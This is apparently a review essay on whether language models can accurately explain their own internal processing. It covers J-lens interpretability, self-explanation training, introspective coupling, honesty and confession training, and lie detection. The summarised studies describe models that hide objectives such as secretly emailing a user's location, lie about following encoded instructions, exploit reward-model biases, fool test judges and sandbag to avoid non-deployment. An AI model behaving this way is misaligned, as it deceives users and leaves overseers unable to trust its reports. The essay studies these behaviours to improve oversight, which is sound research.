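By the same reasoning, a model that adds 36 and 59 in one step may have no intermediate result to report, which would fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook explanation. Dehaene and Naccache also make this connection, but note that there is still little evidence for it. They think human introspection is similarly limited, working mainly for slow, serial thought.

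The arithmetic evidence is ambiguous. When swapping a number has no effect, the model may be calculating outside the J-space, or it may represent the number in a way that doesn't match the J-lens vector for that token. Gurnee and colleagues note this about the 48 failed swaps with small numbers, and it seems to apply to 4 and 17 as well.

Even where the prediction holds, it mostly concerns results rather than methods. Nanda points out that the J-lens identifies the variables a model stores but doesn't reveal much about how the model computes them. "Doubled" is a partial exception because it represents an operation. But a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model combined them, and it's unclear whether the J-space contains that information in some other form.

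The timing of the question may also matter. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was asked one of two questions before reading the same text. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-space. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the text. This suggests that telling a model in advance that it will have to explain a step could make that step easier to report. The instruction might also change how the model does the task, in which case the explanation would be accurate only for runs with that instruction.

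### Is the link to report true by construction?

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on a model's words, so it is bound to find directions that affect those words. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some link between these directions and what the model reports follows from this method, but the question is whether their results show anything more.

The researchers' main evidence comes from concept vectors made without the J-lens, using Lindsey's method for injection. They split each vector into its J-space and non-J-space components and scaled the two to the same size. The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. But when the model was asked to think of an item and name it, swapping this component moved the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the non-J-space component. The non-J-space rate fell to zero when the researchers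 also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

This result follows partly from the definition of the non-J-space component, which is what remains after removing the directions that best promote particular words. We would therefore expect it to have less effect on which word the model says. The result wasn't guaranteed, because that component might still have affected reports in ways that an average over ordinary text misses. But the comparison is better evidence about how small the reportable part of a concept is than about why that part is reportable.

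The results on silent reasoning are more convincing, because the definition doesn't require a model to calculate with the words it might say. This test used a separate set of 90 questions and again built the representation of the hidden step without the J-lens. Swapping the representation's J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the concept's J-space content was held fixed. The continuation task is also evidence against the effect being purely built in, since swapping "Spanish" for "French" could have changed the language the model wrote in but didn't.

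Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors have unusually strong effects on later components, with the next layer's MLP amplifying them by up to about ten times as much as random directions. They interpret this as a sign that the J-space broadcasts information across the network. In their invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise the related objection that a method that looks for directions with a large effect on the output will tend to find directions with large effects inside the network too. One of Gurnee and colleagues' controls rotates the J-lens vectors while preserving the angles between them. This rules out an explanation based on the vectors' arrangement, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the rotated vectors weren't selected for their effect on the output.

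### Whether the J-space is a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for both reasoning and report. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory, including specialised modules that all receive the same information. They find strong support for the weakest claim and suggestive evidence for a unified stream, but no demonstration of such modules.

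The weakest claim may be enough to decide whether a particular explanation is grounded. If a representation of "spider" both led to the answer and caused the model to mention spiders, it doesn't matter much whether the same mechanism handles arithmetic. It does matter for generalising, because if different kinds of reportable representation depend on separate mechanisms, success with animals and countries is weak evidence that a model can report why it refused a request.

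Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic about the parallel with the brain and call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but they have reservations about how closely the J-space resembles the human workspace. Information either enters the human workspace fully or not at all, and working memory holds only three or four items, whereas about 25 J-lens vectors can be active at once. Loops between brain regions also sustain the human workspace, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token.

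Gurnee and colleagues responded to the first two points with new experiments. They fed the model blends of two country names and found that early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through mostly settled on one country. They also found that several active vectors often express a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any position across the whole middle band, and only one or two at any single layer. This limit could also affect explanations, since a long chain of silent steps is unlikely to be present all at once, though the model could still use attention to retrieve earlier steps from earlier positions.

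Nanda sets aside the comparison with the brain but is persuaded that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results. Nanda's team replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they aren't unique to Claude. But one control looked weaker in Qwen, because for some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step. A model might name the capital of the country that makes champagne by combining a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without first identifying France. It would still answer Paris, but the explanation "champagne comes from France, and its capital is Paris" would describe two steps when the model had taken one.

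Nanda also expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to produce false positives. Many concepts don't correspond to a single token, and a model may use a private format for information that only one later circuit uses. A word's absence from the J-lens output is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't report the concept. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens showed only "phot" when the hidden step was photosynthesis. An extended version for whole words ranked "photosynthesis" near the top.

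## Training a model to explain its own behaviour

Even when a model can report on its representations, ordinary training does little to make it use them when it explains itself. Researchers have tried to change this by fine-tuning models on correct explanations of their own behaviour. People can't write these explanations because they don't know what happened inside the model, so researchers get them by running experiments on it.

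### Where the correct explanations come from

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question:

- What does a given direction in the residual stream respond to? The answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically generated descriptions of features.
- How would the model's answer change if researchers patched a state? For example, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" while one of its states comes from a run about Rome. The researchers carried out the patch and recorded the answer.
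- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "The answer is B"? The researchers deleted the hint and ran the model again.

For the first two kinds, they inserted the direction or state into the model's input as if it were a word. They then trained one model on explanations of its own behaviour and a different model on the same explanations.

| Task | Model explained | Score when it explains itself | Score when the other model explains it |
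|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features (similarity to the database, out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Predicting the effect of a patch (% exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint (% exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

Without this training, Qwen3-8B got only 5.0% of the patching questions and 8.9% of the hint questions exactly right.

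### What the self-advantage consists of

For features, the advantage seems to come mostly from having the vector in a familiar format. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar training, described Llama-3.1-8B's features just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the vectors into its own format, and 74.1 when it started with a conversion trained beforehand. Self-explanation is therefore a practical way to label features, but its success is weak evidence about ordinary explanations, where the model is not given the relevant state.

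In the patching task, withholding the patched state reduced Qwen's exact matches only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still above Llama's score with the state. Most of Qwen's success must therefore have come from the sentence and the description of the patch, perhaps combined with its knowledge of how it usually completes such sentences.

The hint task produced the largest advantage, and self-simulation could explain it. A model can work out what it would answer without the hint by running its usual computation on the question while disregarding the hint. A different model running its own computation would often get a different answer.

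This result conflicts with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that the same two models had no advantage in predicting how prompt edits would change their own responses. One difference is that Li and colleagues required the model to name its new answer, whereas Karvonen's questions needed only a yes or no. Llama was only slightly better than Qwen at predicting whether Llama's answer would change (a score of 74.2 against 71.3). But Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting whether Qwen's answer would change (87.0 against 70.5), so the question format can't fully explain the conflict.

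Training also complicates the claim that these models explain themselves. Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to explain the original, which they kept frozen. Training can change how the copy behaves, so a copy that learned the task perfectly would describe the model as it was before training.

### When behaviour changes and the labels do not

*Introspective Coupling* examines what happens to a model's explanations when its behaviour drifts in this way. The researchers recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and turned each pair of answers into a fixed label, such as "The response would change to B". They then trained the model on these labels while penalising changes to its answers:

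loss = average of [−log p(e | q)] + λ · average of [KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

The first term, the explanation term, is small when the model gives a high probability to the labelled explanation e after the question q about removing the hint. The second, the behavioural regularizer, compares the original model's probabilities p₀ for each answer y with the current model's probabilities p, and is zero if they are identical. The regularizer's weight, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

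Suppose the model gives the labelled explanation a probability of 0.5, so the first term is 0.69. Suppose it also originally chose A over B with 80% probability and now does so with 60%. The regularizer is then 0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The total loss of 0.78 would fall if the model either gave the explanation a higher probability or moved back towards choosing A 80% of the time.

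The regularizer limits drift but doesn't eliminate it. In the paper's worked example, training changes the answer to one question:

| | Answer with the hint | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | It would change to B |
| Trained model | B | B | It would remain B |

The label still describes the original model, so a model that had only learned to reproduce such labels should predict that its answer would change to B. The trained model instead predicts that its answer would remain B, which matches its current behaviour.

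This was tested on held-out questions where the old and new behaviour required different explanations. In the hint task, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour on 79% of these questions. The figure was 82% for judging whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong, where the edit removed a system prompt. It was 63% for predicting whether a stated user role would affect a refusal, which was harder because the model had to predict a property of a free-form reply.

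Without the regularizer, the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the current one. This shows that training on self-explanations can teach a model to describe something other than itself.

The new behaviour might have been easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, the same as the trained model's score at explaining the original, while the trained model explained itself with about 88% accuracy. It is harder to rule out that explanation training, which caused the new behaviour, changed the model's answers to fit the explanations it was learning to give.

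### How closely the labels must match

The researchers suspected that a model's explanations track its behaviour only if the labels mostly match what the model does during training. They tested this by rewriting the labels at every training step so that a chosen fraction matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. When at least 70% of the labels matched, the explanations fitted the current model better than the original model. At 60% or less, the explanations were much less accurate for both models. The trained model remained roughly as similar to the original throughout, so the share of matching labels mattered more than that similarity.

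A plausible reason is that when the labels usually match the model's own answers, the easiest way to predict them is to reuse the computation that produces those answers. Reuse helps less as the labels match the answers less often.

Another test replaced Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, while still regularizing Qwen's answers towards its own. The two sets of labels agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when all the labels described Llama, Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. A model that was just imitating its labels should have become better at describing Llama than at describing itself.

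The Llama result is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold near 0.7, because coupling survived with much lower agreement. The learning rate may partly explain this. The threshold experiment used a higher rate because even many wrong labels did little damage at the usual one. The threshold is therefore probably specific to that setup.

Two other results complicate the account. Raising the learning rate made the model's behaviour drift further from its labels, yet widened the margin by which its explanations matched its current behaviour better than those labels. Training adapters instead of all the weights produced the effect only when the adapters were large, with a rank of at least 96. With smaller adapters, the model's behaviour also drifted, but its explanations didn't change to match.

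### Explaining behaviour learned elsewhere

The strongest evidence that explanations can follow behaviour comes from changing the behaviour with separate data. Alongside the usual explanation training, Qwen learned to answer nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The training data for these questions included the answers but no explanations of how a hint would affect them. Qwen still explained its behaviour on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining that behaviour.

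The model's explanations were 79.8% accurate on nonsense questions that had not appeared in any part of training. The model followed the hint on these questions, so a correct explanation had to name the option it would have chosen without the hint. General knowledge could not help it guess that option, because none of the four options was right and its unhinted choices were spread almost evenly among them. The model very likely used self-simulation again, finding the option with the same computation that would have produced the answer.

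The new behaviour here came from data without explanations, which also makes it less likely that the coupling arises only because behaviour shifts to fit explanations. Results were similar with more realistic additions, including ordinary conversations and warm, empathetic replies that made the model more sycophantic. The model's explanations still fit its new behaviour better than its old.

### What the patching correlation establishes

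If the trained model reuses its answering computation, changes to the internal states behind its answers should also change its explanations. The researchers took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied states between the two at many layers and tokens and measured

effect = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target)

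where ℓ is an output logit, the source is the run that supplied the state and the target is the run that received it. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the source run's output. They did this once for the model's answer and once for its explanation. Across patching locations, the two sets of effects correlated at 0.89.

A high correlation is partly expected, because the explanation prompt contains the same question and hint as the answer prompt. Two separate circuits that both use the hint would both be sensitive to patches there. The model trained without the regularizer indicates how much correlation can arise without coupling. It learned from the same labels, but its explanations didn't follow its own behaviour, and its correlation was still 0.527. The evidence for coupling is therefore the rise from 0.527 to 0.89. The original model's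 correlation of 0.20 is a less useful baseline, because that model could hardly do the explanation task.

Even the better baseline differs in more than one way. Without the regularizer, the model's answers to hinted questions changed a great deal, which could lower the correlation for reasons unrelated to shared circuits. A stronger control would train one regularized model to answer both "How would your answer change?" and "How would Llama's answer change?" about the same question and hint, with correct labels for each. Where the two models behave differently, a patch that changes Qwen's answer should change its explanation of itself but not its explanation of Llama. Like the controls in the cue experiment, this one would isolate the relevant variable, which here is whose behaviour the model explains.

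The correlation is also much weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which it has to work out to explain the hint's effect. Patching effects on the explanation and on this unhinted answer correlated only when the patch came from a question whose answer would change and went into one whose answer wouldn't. The largest effects were about half the size of those on the hinted answer. This test was noisier because the two prompts no longer shared the patched tokens, but the result still leaves the connection to the unhinted answer less certain.

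### How training can teach imitation

A model can learn to give correct explanations without learning to use information about its internal processing. For example, it might learn that hints tend to affect answers to difficult questions, and then say that a hint influenced its answer whenever a question looks difficult. Or it might learn stock phrases for admitting an influence and the kinds of prompt that call for them.

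Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They added cues to questions, such as the opinion of a supposed Stanford professor, and had a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and they trained it on the rewrite.

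On one set of logic problems, this raised the share of influenced answers that the second model could detect from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to unfamiliar cues and datasets. A combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues that argued for an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. Training on more varied changes to questions, such as replacing "most" with "least", improved the second model's accuracy by only about 2 points. Neither kind of training helped with the other's task.

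The low false-alarm rate shows that the model wasn't simply claiming that every cue had influenced it. However, the narrow transfer suggests that it learned about particular kinds of influence more than it gained a general ability to detect them. Hase and Potts suggest that the model may also have failed on opposing cues because language models often handle negation badly.

Training on reasoning can also make an explanation true by changing how the model reaches its answer. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when their husband had said he would have it in the morning, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no without citing the user's opinion. Afterwards, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, said it would defer to the user, and then answered no. That statement comes before the answer and may now help cause it.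 If so, the new explanation is accurate, but it may not describe how the model reached its old answer.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this ambiguity in general terms. They propose training models so that their self-descriptions and behaviour are consistent, using an objective that scores the two together. A model can improve that score by correcting its description or by changing its behaviour to match the description. They see uses for both, but warn of degenerate solutions, such as a model that becomes so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

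*Self-CTRL* (2026) scores explanations by how well they predict behaviour. It gives the example "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'", which would be very easy to use for prediction, and which a model could make true by adopting that foolish rule. To prevent this, the paper recommends combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift. The regularizer in *Introspective Coupling* limits drift.

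### Transfer to new kinds of task

If a model has learned to use information about itself, the skill should extend beyond the task it was trained on. When Karvonen and colleagues published their study in August 2026, they knew of no earlier training on causal self-reports that had transferred to an entirely held-out setting. Most earlier work had trained and tested models on hints, and each model in *Introspective Coupling* learned to explain its behaviour on only one task, even when that behaviour changed.

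Karvonen and colleagues built their training data from unexpected behaviour in real conversations. An AI investigator found a surprising response, edited the prompt in several ways, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred after each edit. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by 15 or less.

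Training on yes-or-no questions about these edits also improved predictions about planted hints, which the training hadn't targeted. This transfer doesn't require self-knowledge, because the trained models only reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts, and a different model trained on the same data did equally well.

Training models to give open-ended explanations worked less reliably. In the hint setting, only the larger of the two models, Qwen3.5-397B, improved noticeably at identifying when a hint had mattered, from 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made stronger models' predictions worse. Models can apparently be taught to answer "Would this edit change your response?" much more easily than "Why did you do that?", which requires them to find the cause themselves.

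Other kinds of training may transfer further. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves generalization across formats of self-report, but it does not establish what information the models use. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that answers questions about the assistant. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and can read its internal states. It learned to predict the assistant's replies and to identify hidden instructions behind them, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate.

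The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 on five evaluations that differed from its training, including spotting sycophancy and false claims to have run code. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers interpret this gap as evidence of privileged access, but those two models are a weak comparison. A more capable outside model without this training scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone, so a better reader could find the same information there. Training that stronger model on the observer's data would give a fairer estimate of how much the shared weights contribute.

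The training data also allow for reconstruction. The researchers removed the hidden instructions from the observer's context when training it to identify them, so it had to infer them from the assistant's reply. That part of the training rewards careful reading of the reply, which any outside model could learn to do.

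## Whether honesty training extends to reports about internal processes

Researchers can get correct explanations by running experiments on a model, but this is slow, and for many questions about a model's reasoning no experiment gives a clear answer. Honesty training rewards a model for telling the truth about things people can check, such as whether an answer was right or whether the model followed an instruction. Developers hope the model will then also be honest about things they can't check, such as why it made a choice.

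### Three requirements for an honest report

An honest report about an internal process requires three things. Information about the process must reach the part of the model that produces the report (access), the model must be disposed to pass it on (willingness), and the model must be able to put it into words (expression).

The same false report can have different causes. Suppose a model picks a hotel because it is first on the list, then says that it chose by price. The model may have produced the report without any information about position. It may have had this information but withheld it because it learned in training that people dislike such answers. Or it may represent the effect of position in a form that it can't put into words. Only the second case is dishonesty in the ordinary sense, which is what honesty training is meant to correct.

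Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 looks like a lack of access, since the model had no obvious reason to hide how it adds. Gemma's failure to report injected concepts looks more like a lack of willingness. It reported far more of them after researchers removed the directions that lead it to refuse requests, so the model must already have contained the information.

### The argument for generalization

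If a model's tasks and descriptions share mechanisms, there is a reason to expect honesty training to generalize:

1. Training on checkable questions makes the model's reports depend more on what it represents internally and less on what sounds good.
2. The model uses the same reporting process for questions that nobody can check.
3. Information about the task computation reaches that process.
4. Training on checkable questions therefore also improves reports about the task computation.

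A shared mechanism would establish the third premise for the task in question and make the second more plausible. The model would then lack only a tendency to report honestly, which training can provide.

The first premise fails if the model can earn its reward without using any information about how it produced the answer. To admit a wrong answer, for example, it can reread the question and the answer and mark them as it would mark anyone's work. The same skill applied to the hotel choice yields a sensible guess about price. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if someone who saw only the model's output could have written the training labels, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that person.

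The second premise fails if different reports have different sources. For example, Gemma's stated confidence mostly comes from an evaluation of its finished answer. A model could learn to report that evaluation more honestly while explaining its choices exactly as before.

The third premise fails wherever the task computation and the report are separate. Making such a model more willing to report doesn't give it any more information about the task computation. It may even confabulate more, because the training rewards admissions. Experiments on introspective coupling suggest that training can sometimes give a model's reports access to the task computation, but the labels in those experiments described how the model's own answers would change. Labels that only mark an answer as right or wrong put much less pressure on the model to use the task computation in its reports.

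### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

The most striking evidence of generalization comes from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026), first released in November 2025. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made two short conversations from each question. In one, the assistant answers correctly and then confirms its answer was true, and in the other, it answers incorrectly and then admits its answer was false. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all the assistant's messages, so the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

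They then tested it on four long tasks, each with a hidden objective. In one, the model had to plan a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. In another, it tutored the user while trying to get them to visit a suspicious link. The system prompt, the instructions given before the conversation, contained the objective and told the model to keep it confidential. After the task, an interrogator asked whether the model had hidden goals.

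Li and colleagues scored the replies with F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are correct) and recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so it scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to an objective in at most 1% of control runs. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

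This is a large change in willingness, and it extends to cases far from the training data. But it isn't evidence of access to internal processes, because the objective was written in the prompt and the model could answer honestly by repeating it. The model described what its instructions told it to do whether or not it had succeeded, and success rates ranged from 45% to 100%.

In another test, the fine-tuned model answered questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had written. It still detected hidden objectives much better than the original did, although it revealed fewer details and became easier to mislead with an innocent cover story. Much of its ability therefore doesn't depend on having done the task itself. Some of the improvement may come from the model obeying instructions less, since disclosing the objective meant breaking one. When system and user instructions conflicted,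 the original followed the system prompt 72% of the time and the fine-tuned model 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but probably wasn't the main cause.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to objectives a model acquires in training, which the model may be unable to describe.

### Why there has to be a lie to correct

Li and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the admissions alone, with the wrong answers given as context. The model no longer learned to make mistakes, and most of the generalization disappeared. Detection fell sharply on two of the tasks, and the model revealed no details of any objective.

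A plausible explanation is that this training had almost nothing to correct, and rewarding a model for honest replies it would have given anyway probably won't change much elsewhere. GPT-4.1 could already say with 99% accuracy whether its previous answer was true. Teaching it to give false answers, without any examples of admissions, reduced that accuracy to 72%. In the full version of the training, the model learned to give false answers and to be honest about them at the same time, so the examples of honesty had a real tendency to counteract.

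Another experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. On these questions, a true report about an answer differed from one that matched the model's belief. Training the model to call its answers false, which was correct, mostly removed the generalization. Training it to call them true, which matched its belief, restored much of it. This is fairly good evidence that the training generalizes by teaching the model to report what it believes, which supports the first premise of the argument. However, these beliefs were about facts in the world. Extending the result to beliefs about the model's own processing requires a further inference, and the model may not have such beliefs.

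Training a model to make mistakes can make it less accurate. In *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on-policy* (2026), Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by training GPT-4.1 on its own errors, and compared the results with training it on wrong answers it never gave by itself. Of the factual questions the original model had answered correctly, the trained model got 11% wrong after training on its own errors and 48% wrong after training on the other answers.

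But the model trained on its own errors was also much less honest in new settings. In one test, the researchers put a right or wrong answer in the model's mouth and told it to defend the answer and conceal any mistake. After training on foreign answers, its rate of confession was 48 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. After training on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, about the same as for the original model. (The two papers use "on-policy" in nearly opposite ways. For Li and colleagues, it covers mistakes that the model learns to make in training, whatever their source.)

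Chaurasia and colleagues found that training a model to confess its errors transferred equally badly whether the model made those errors 13% or 65% of the time. The strength of the model's belief in an error therefore doesn't seem to matter, at least within that range. This seems to weaken the natural explanation for the poor transfer, which is that a model believes its own errors, so confessing to them doesn't teach it to stop concealing anything. Answers that the model would never give might still be a special case. The experiment used one model and mostly one training run per condition, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4.1's internals to settle the question.

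### How far honesty carries over

Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), led by Rowan Wang, compared many methods using 32 model organisms, which are models that researchers give a known fault so that they can test methods for finding it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers, the best method was to fine-tune the models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. These prompts were unrelated to the tests, yet average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with certain additional prompts. Some of the tested models had learned to lie about a particular fact, so training on unrelated matters made them lie less about it.

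Honesty training carries over less than we might expect if honesty were a single disposition. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that got open models to lie in 12 settings and then trained them to say whether they had lied. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but when they were trained on half of the kinds and tested on the other half, it was only about 0.70 to 0.75. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* found a similar pattern for training on falsehoods. Training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had nearly the same effects elsewhere as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to little unrelated dishonesty.

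These results count against a strong form of the second premise, that a single process produces all of a model's reports. If training a model to recognise one kind of lie helps only moderately with another kind, there is little reason to assume it will help the model explain how it did arithmetic.

### Confessions to things the model no longer does

Rising honesty scores can also be misleading. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in a user's message and to deny doing so. For example, a message asking for a computer script might contain an encoded instruction to reply in Polish. The model followed these instructions 81% of the time and admitted it 0.6% of the time.

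They then trained the model to admit factual errors, following Li and colleagues. Its admission rate rose to 59%, but it now followed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time, so at least 86% of its confessions must have been false. It also confessed in 28% of the conversations that contained no hidden instruction. When asked whether it had a side-objective, it sometimes repeated the wording of its training examples, with replies such as "Yes, my last answer was not the truth".

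Training on 500 examples of ordinary instruction data made the models forget the hidden behaviour just as honesty training did. But in a test that only counts admissions, honesty training would look successful even if the model no longer had the behaviour it admitted to. Basani and colleagues got similar results with the data from Anthropic's honesty study. That study used this kind of model but didn't report whether the models still followed their hidden instructions, so some of the increase in admissions may be false confessions.

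A related problem is that a model organism might not believe that what it says is false, in which case it isn't lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that existing trained models often lack this belief, which makes earlier results from them hard to interpret. Methods based on activations or token probabilities detected lies with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 when the model had been trained to lie, where 0.50 is guessing.

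### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

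Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect confession training to work in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Trying to fool the tests earns more reward on average. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, confessing honestly is the better strategy as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time. This should be easy, since the model can point to the evidence.

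In one experiment, a weak judge graded both the model's answers and its confessions about them. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at detecting bad answers, while the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

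Across OpenAI's tests, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess. If it misbehaved in half of all cases, it confessed in 91% of those, but if it misbehaved in a fifth, it confessed in only 78%. Confessions usually failed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training seems to leave the model mostly willing to confess, but it can't make a model admit a mistake it hasn't detected.

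Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much of the gain from confession training is an improvement in honesty. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in the model's confessions before this training and found none. If the model wasn't lying then, the gains may come from longer and more thorough confessions. OpenAI's researchers replied that the model hadn't simply learned what its grader liked, because the tests used a different judge from training, one that asked about specific misbehaviour. They accepted that thoroughness might explain part of the gain, and false confessions did rise slightly in some tests. But they argued that trying harder to find the truth is close to honesty for most purposes, and noted that the cheating in the word-count experiment had arisen naturally. That experiment had no comparison run without confession training, so the training's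 effect there is uncertain.

The difference between honesty and thoroughness matters a great deal for reports about internal processes, because a model that rereads its answer more carefully can find a sentence with the wrong number of words, but not a cause that left no trace in the text.

One of OpenAI's follow-up results may illustrate this limit. Confessions improved after training on most tests, but seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). According to the prompt, developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers, which the transcript shows, but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

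Barak and colleagues ask, but haven't tested, whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own misbehaviour than about another model's, since it can read the internal states from its own answer. The comparison would be useful, although a model could also do better on its own transcripts because their style is more familiar.

### Whether a separate channel can be more honest

Confessions are also an attempt to make the model behave differently in one kind of output than in its ordinary replies. Anthropic's researchers tried something similar with a specially marked block, in which they trained the model only to be honest. In one version they gave the block its own writing style, and in another they trained the assistant to lie in its ordinary replies to the same questions. The model told the same lies inside the block as outside it, and neither version did better than making the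 assistant more honest in general and then asking it to use the block.

This negative result is evidence about willingness. Whatever leads the assistant to lie seems to affect both kinds of output, so they probably share at least part of that disposition. OpenAI's researchers are cautiously optimistic about a separate channel because of their own results, and Anthropic's researchers still expect that one could work.

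Dietz and colleagues separate the reply from the review more thoroughly, by putting the honest reviewer in an adapter that stays off while the main model replies, so it can't affect the reply. Researchers then switch the adapter on and ask it to review what the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews used for training, and it could see whether each reply came from a neutral prompt or one designed to cause misbehaviour, which a reader of the reply alone wouldn't know.

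The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model and never admit it. One such bias was a preference for replies that mention countries' populations. Because the biases are invented, an outsider has no reason to see anything wrong in a reply that mentions a population. The table gives the results of training on replies from the ordinary Llama.

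| Reviewer | Biased replies detected | Clean replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model without an adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The biased model, adapter active for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The biased model, adapter active only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% |

In the last version, the reviewer reads exactly the states that the main model produced. The version above it performs better, even though its adapter alters those states as the model processes the conversation again. The best result therefore doesn't depend on reading the original states unaltered. The version with altered states may perform better because the adapter learns to amplify signs of misbehaviour when it can process the whole conversation.

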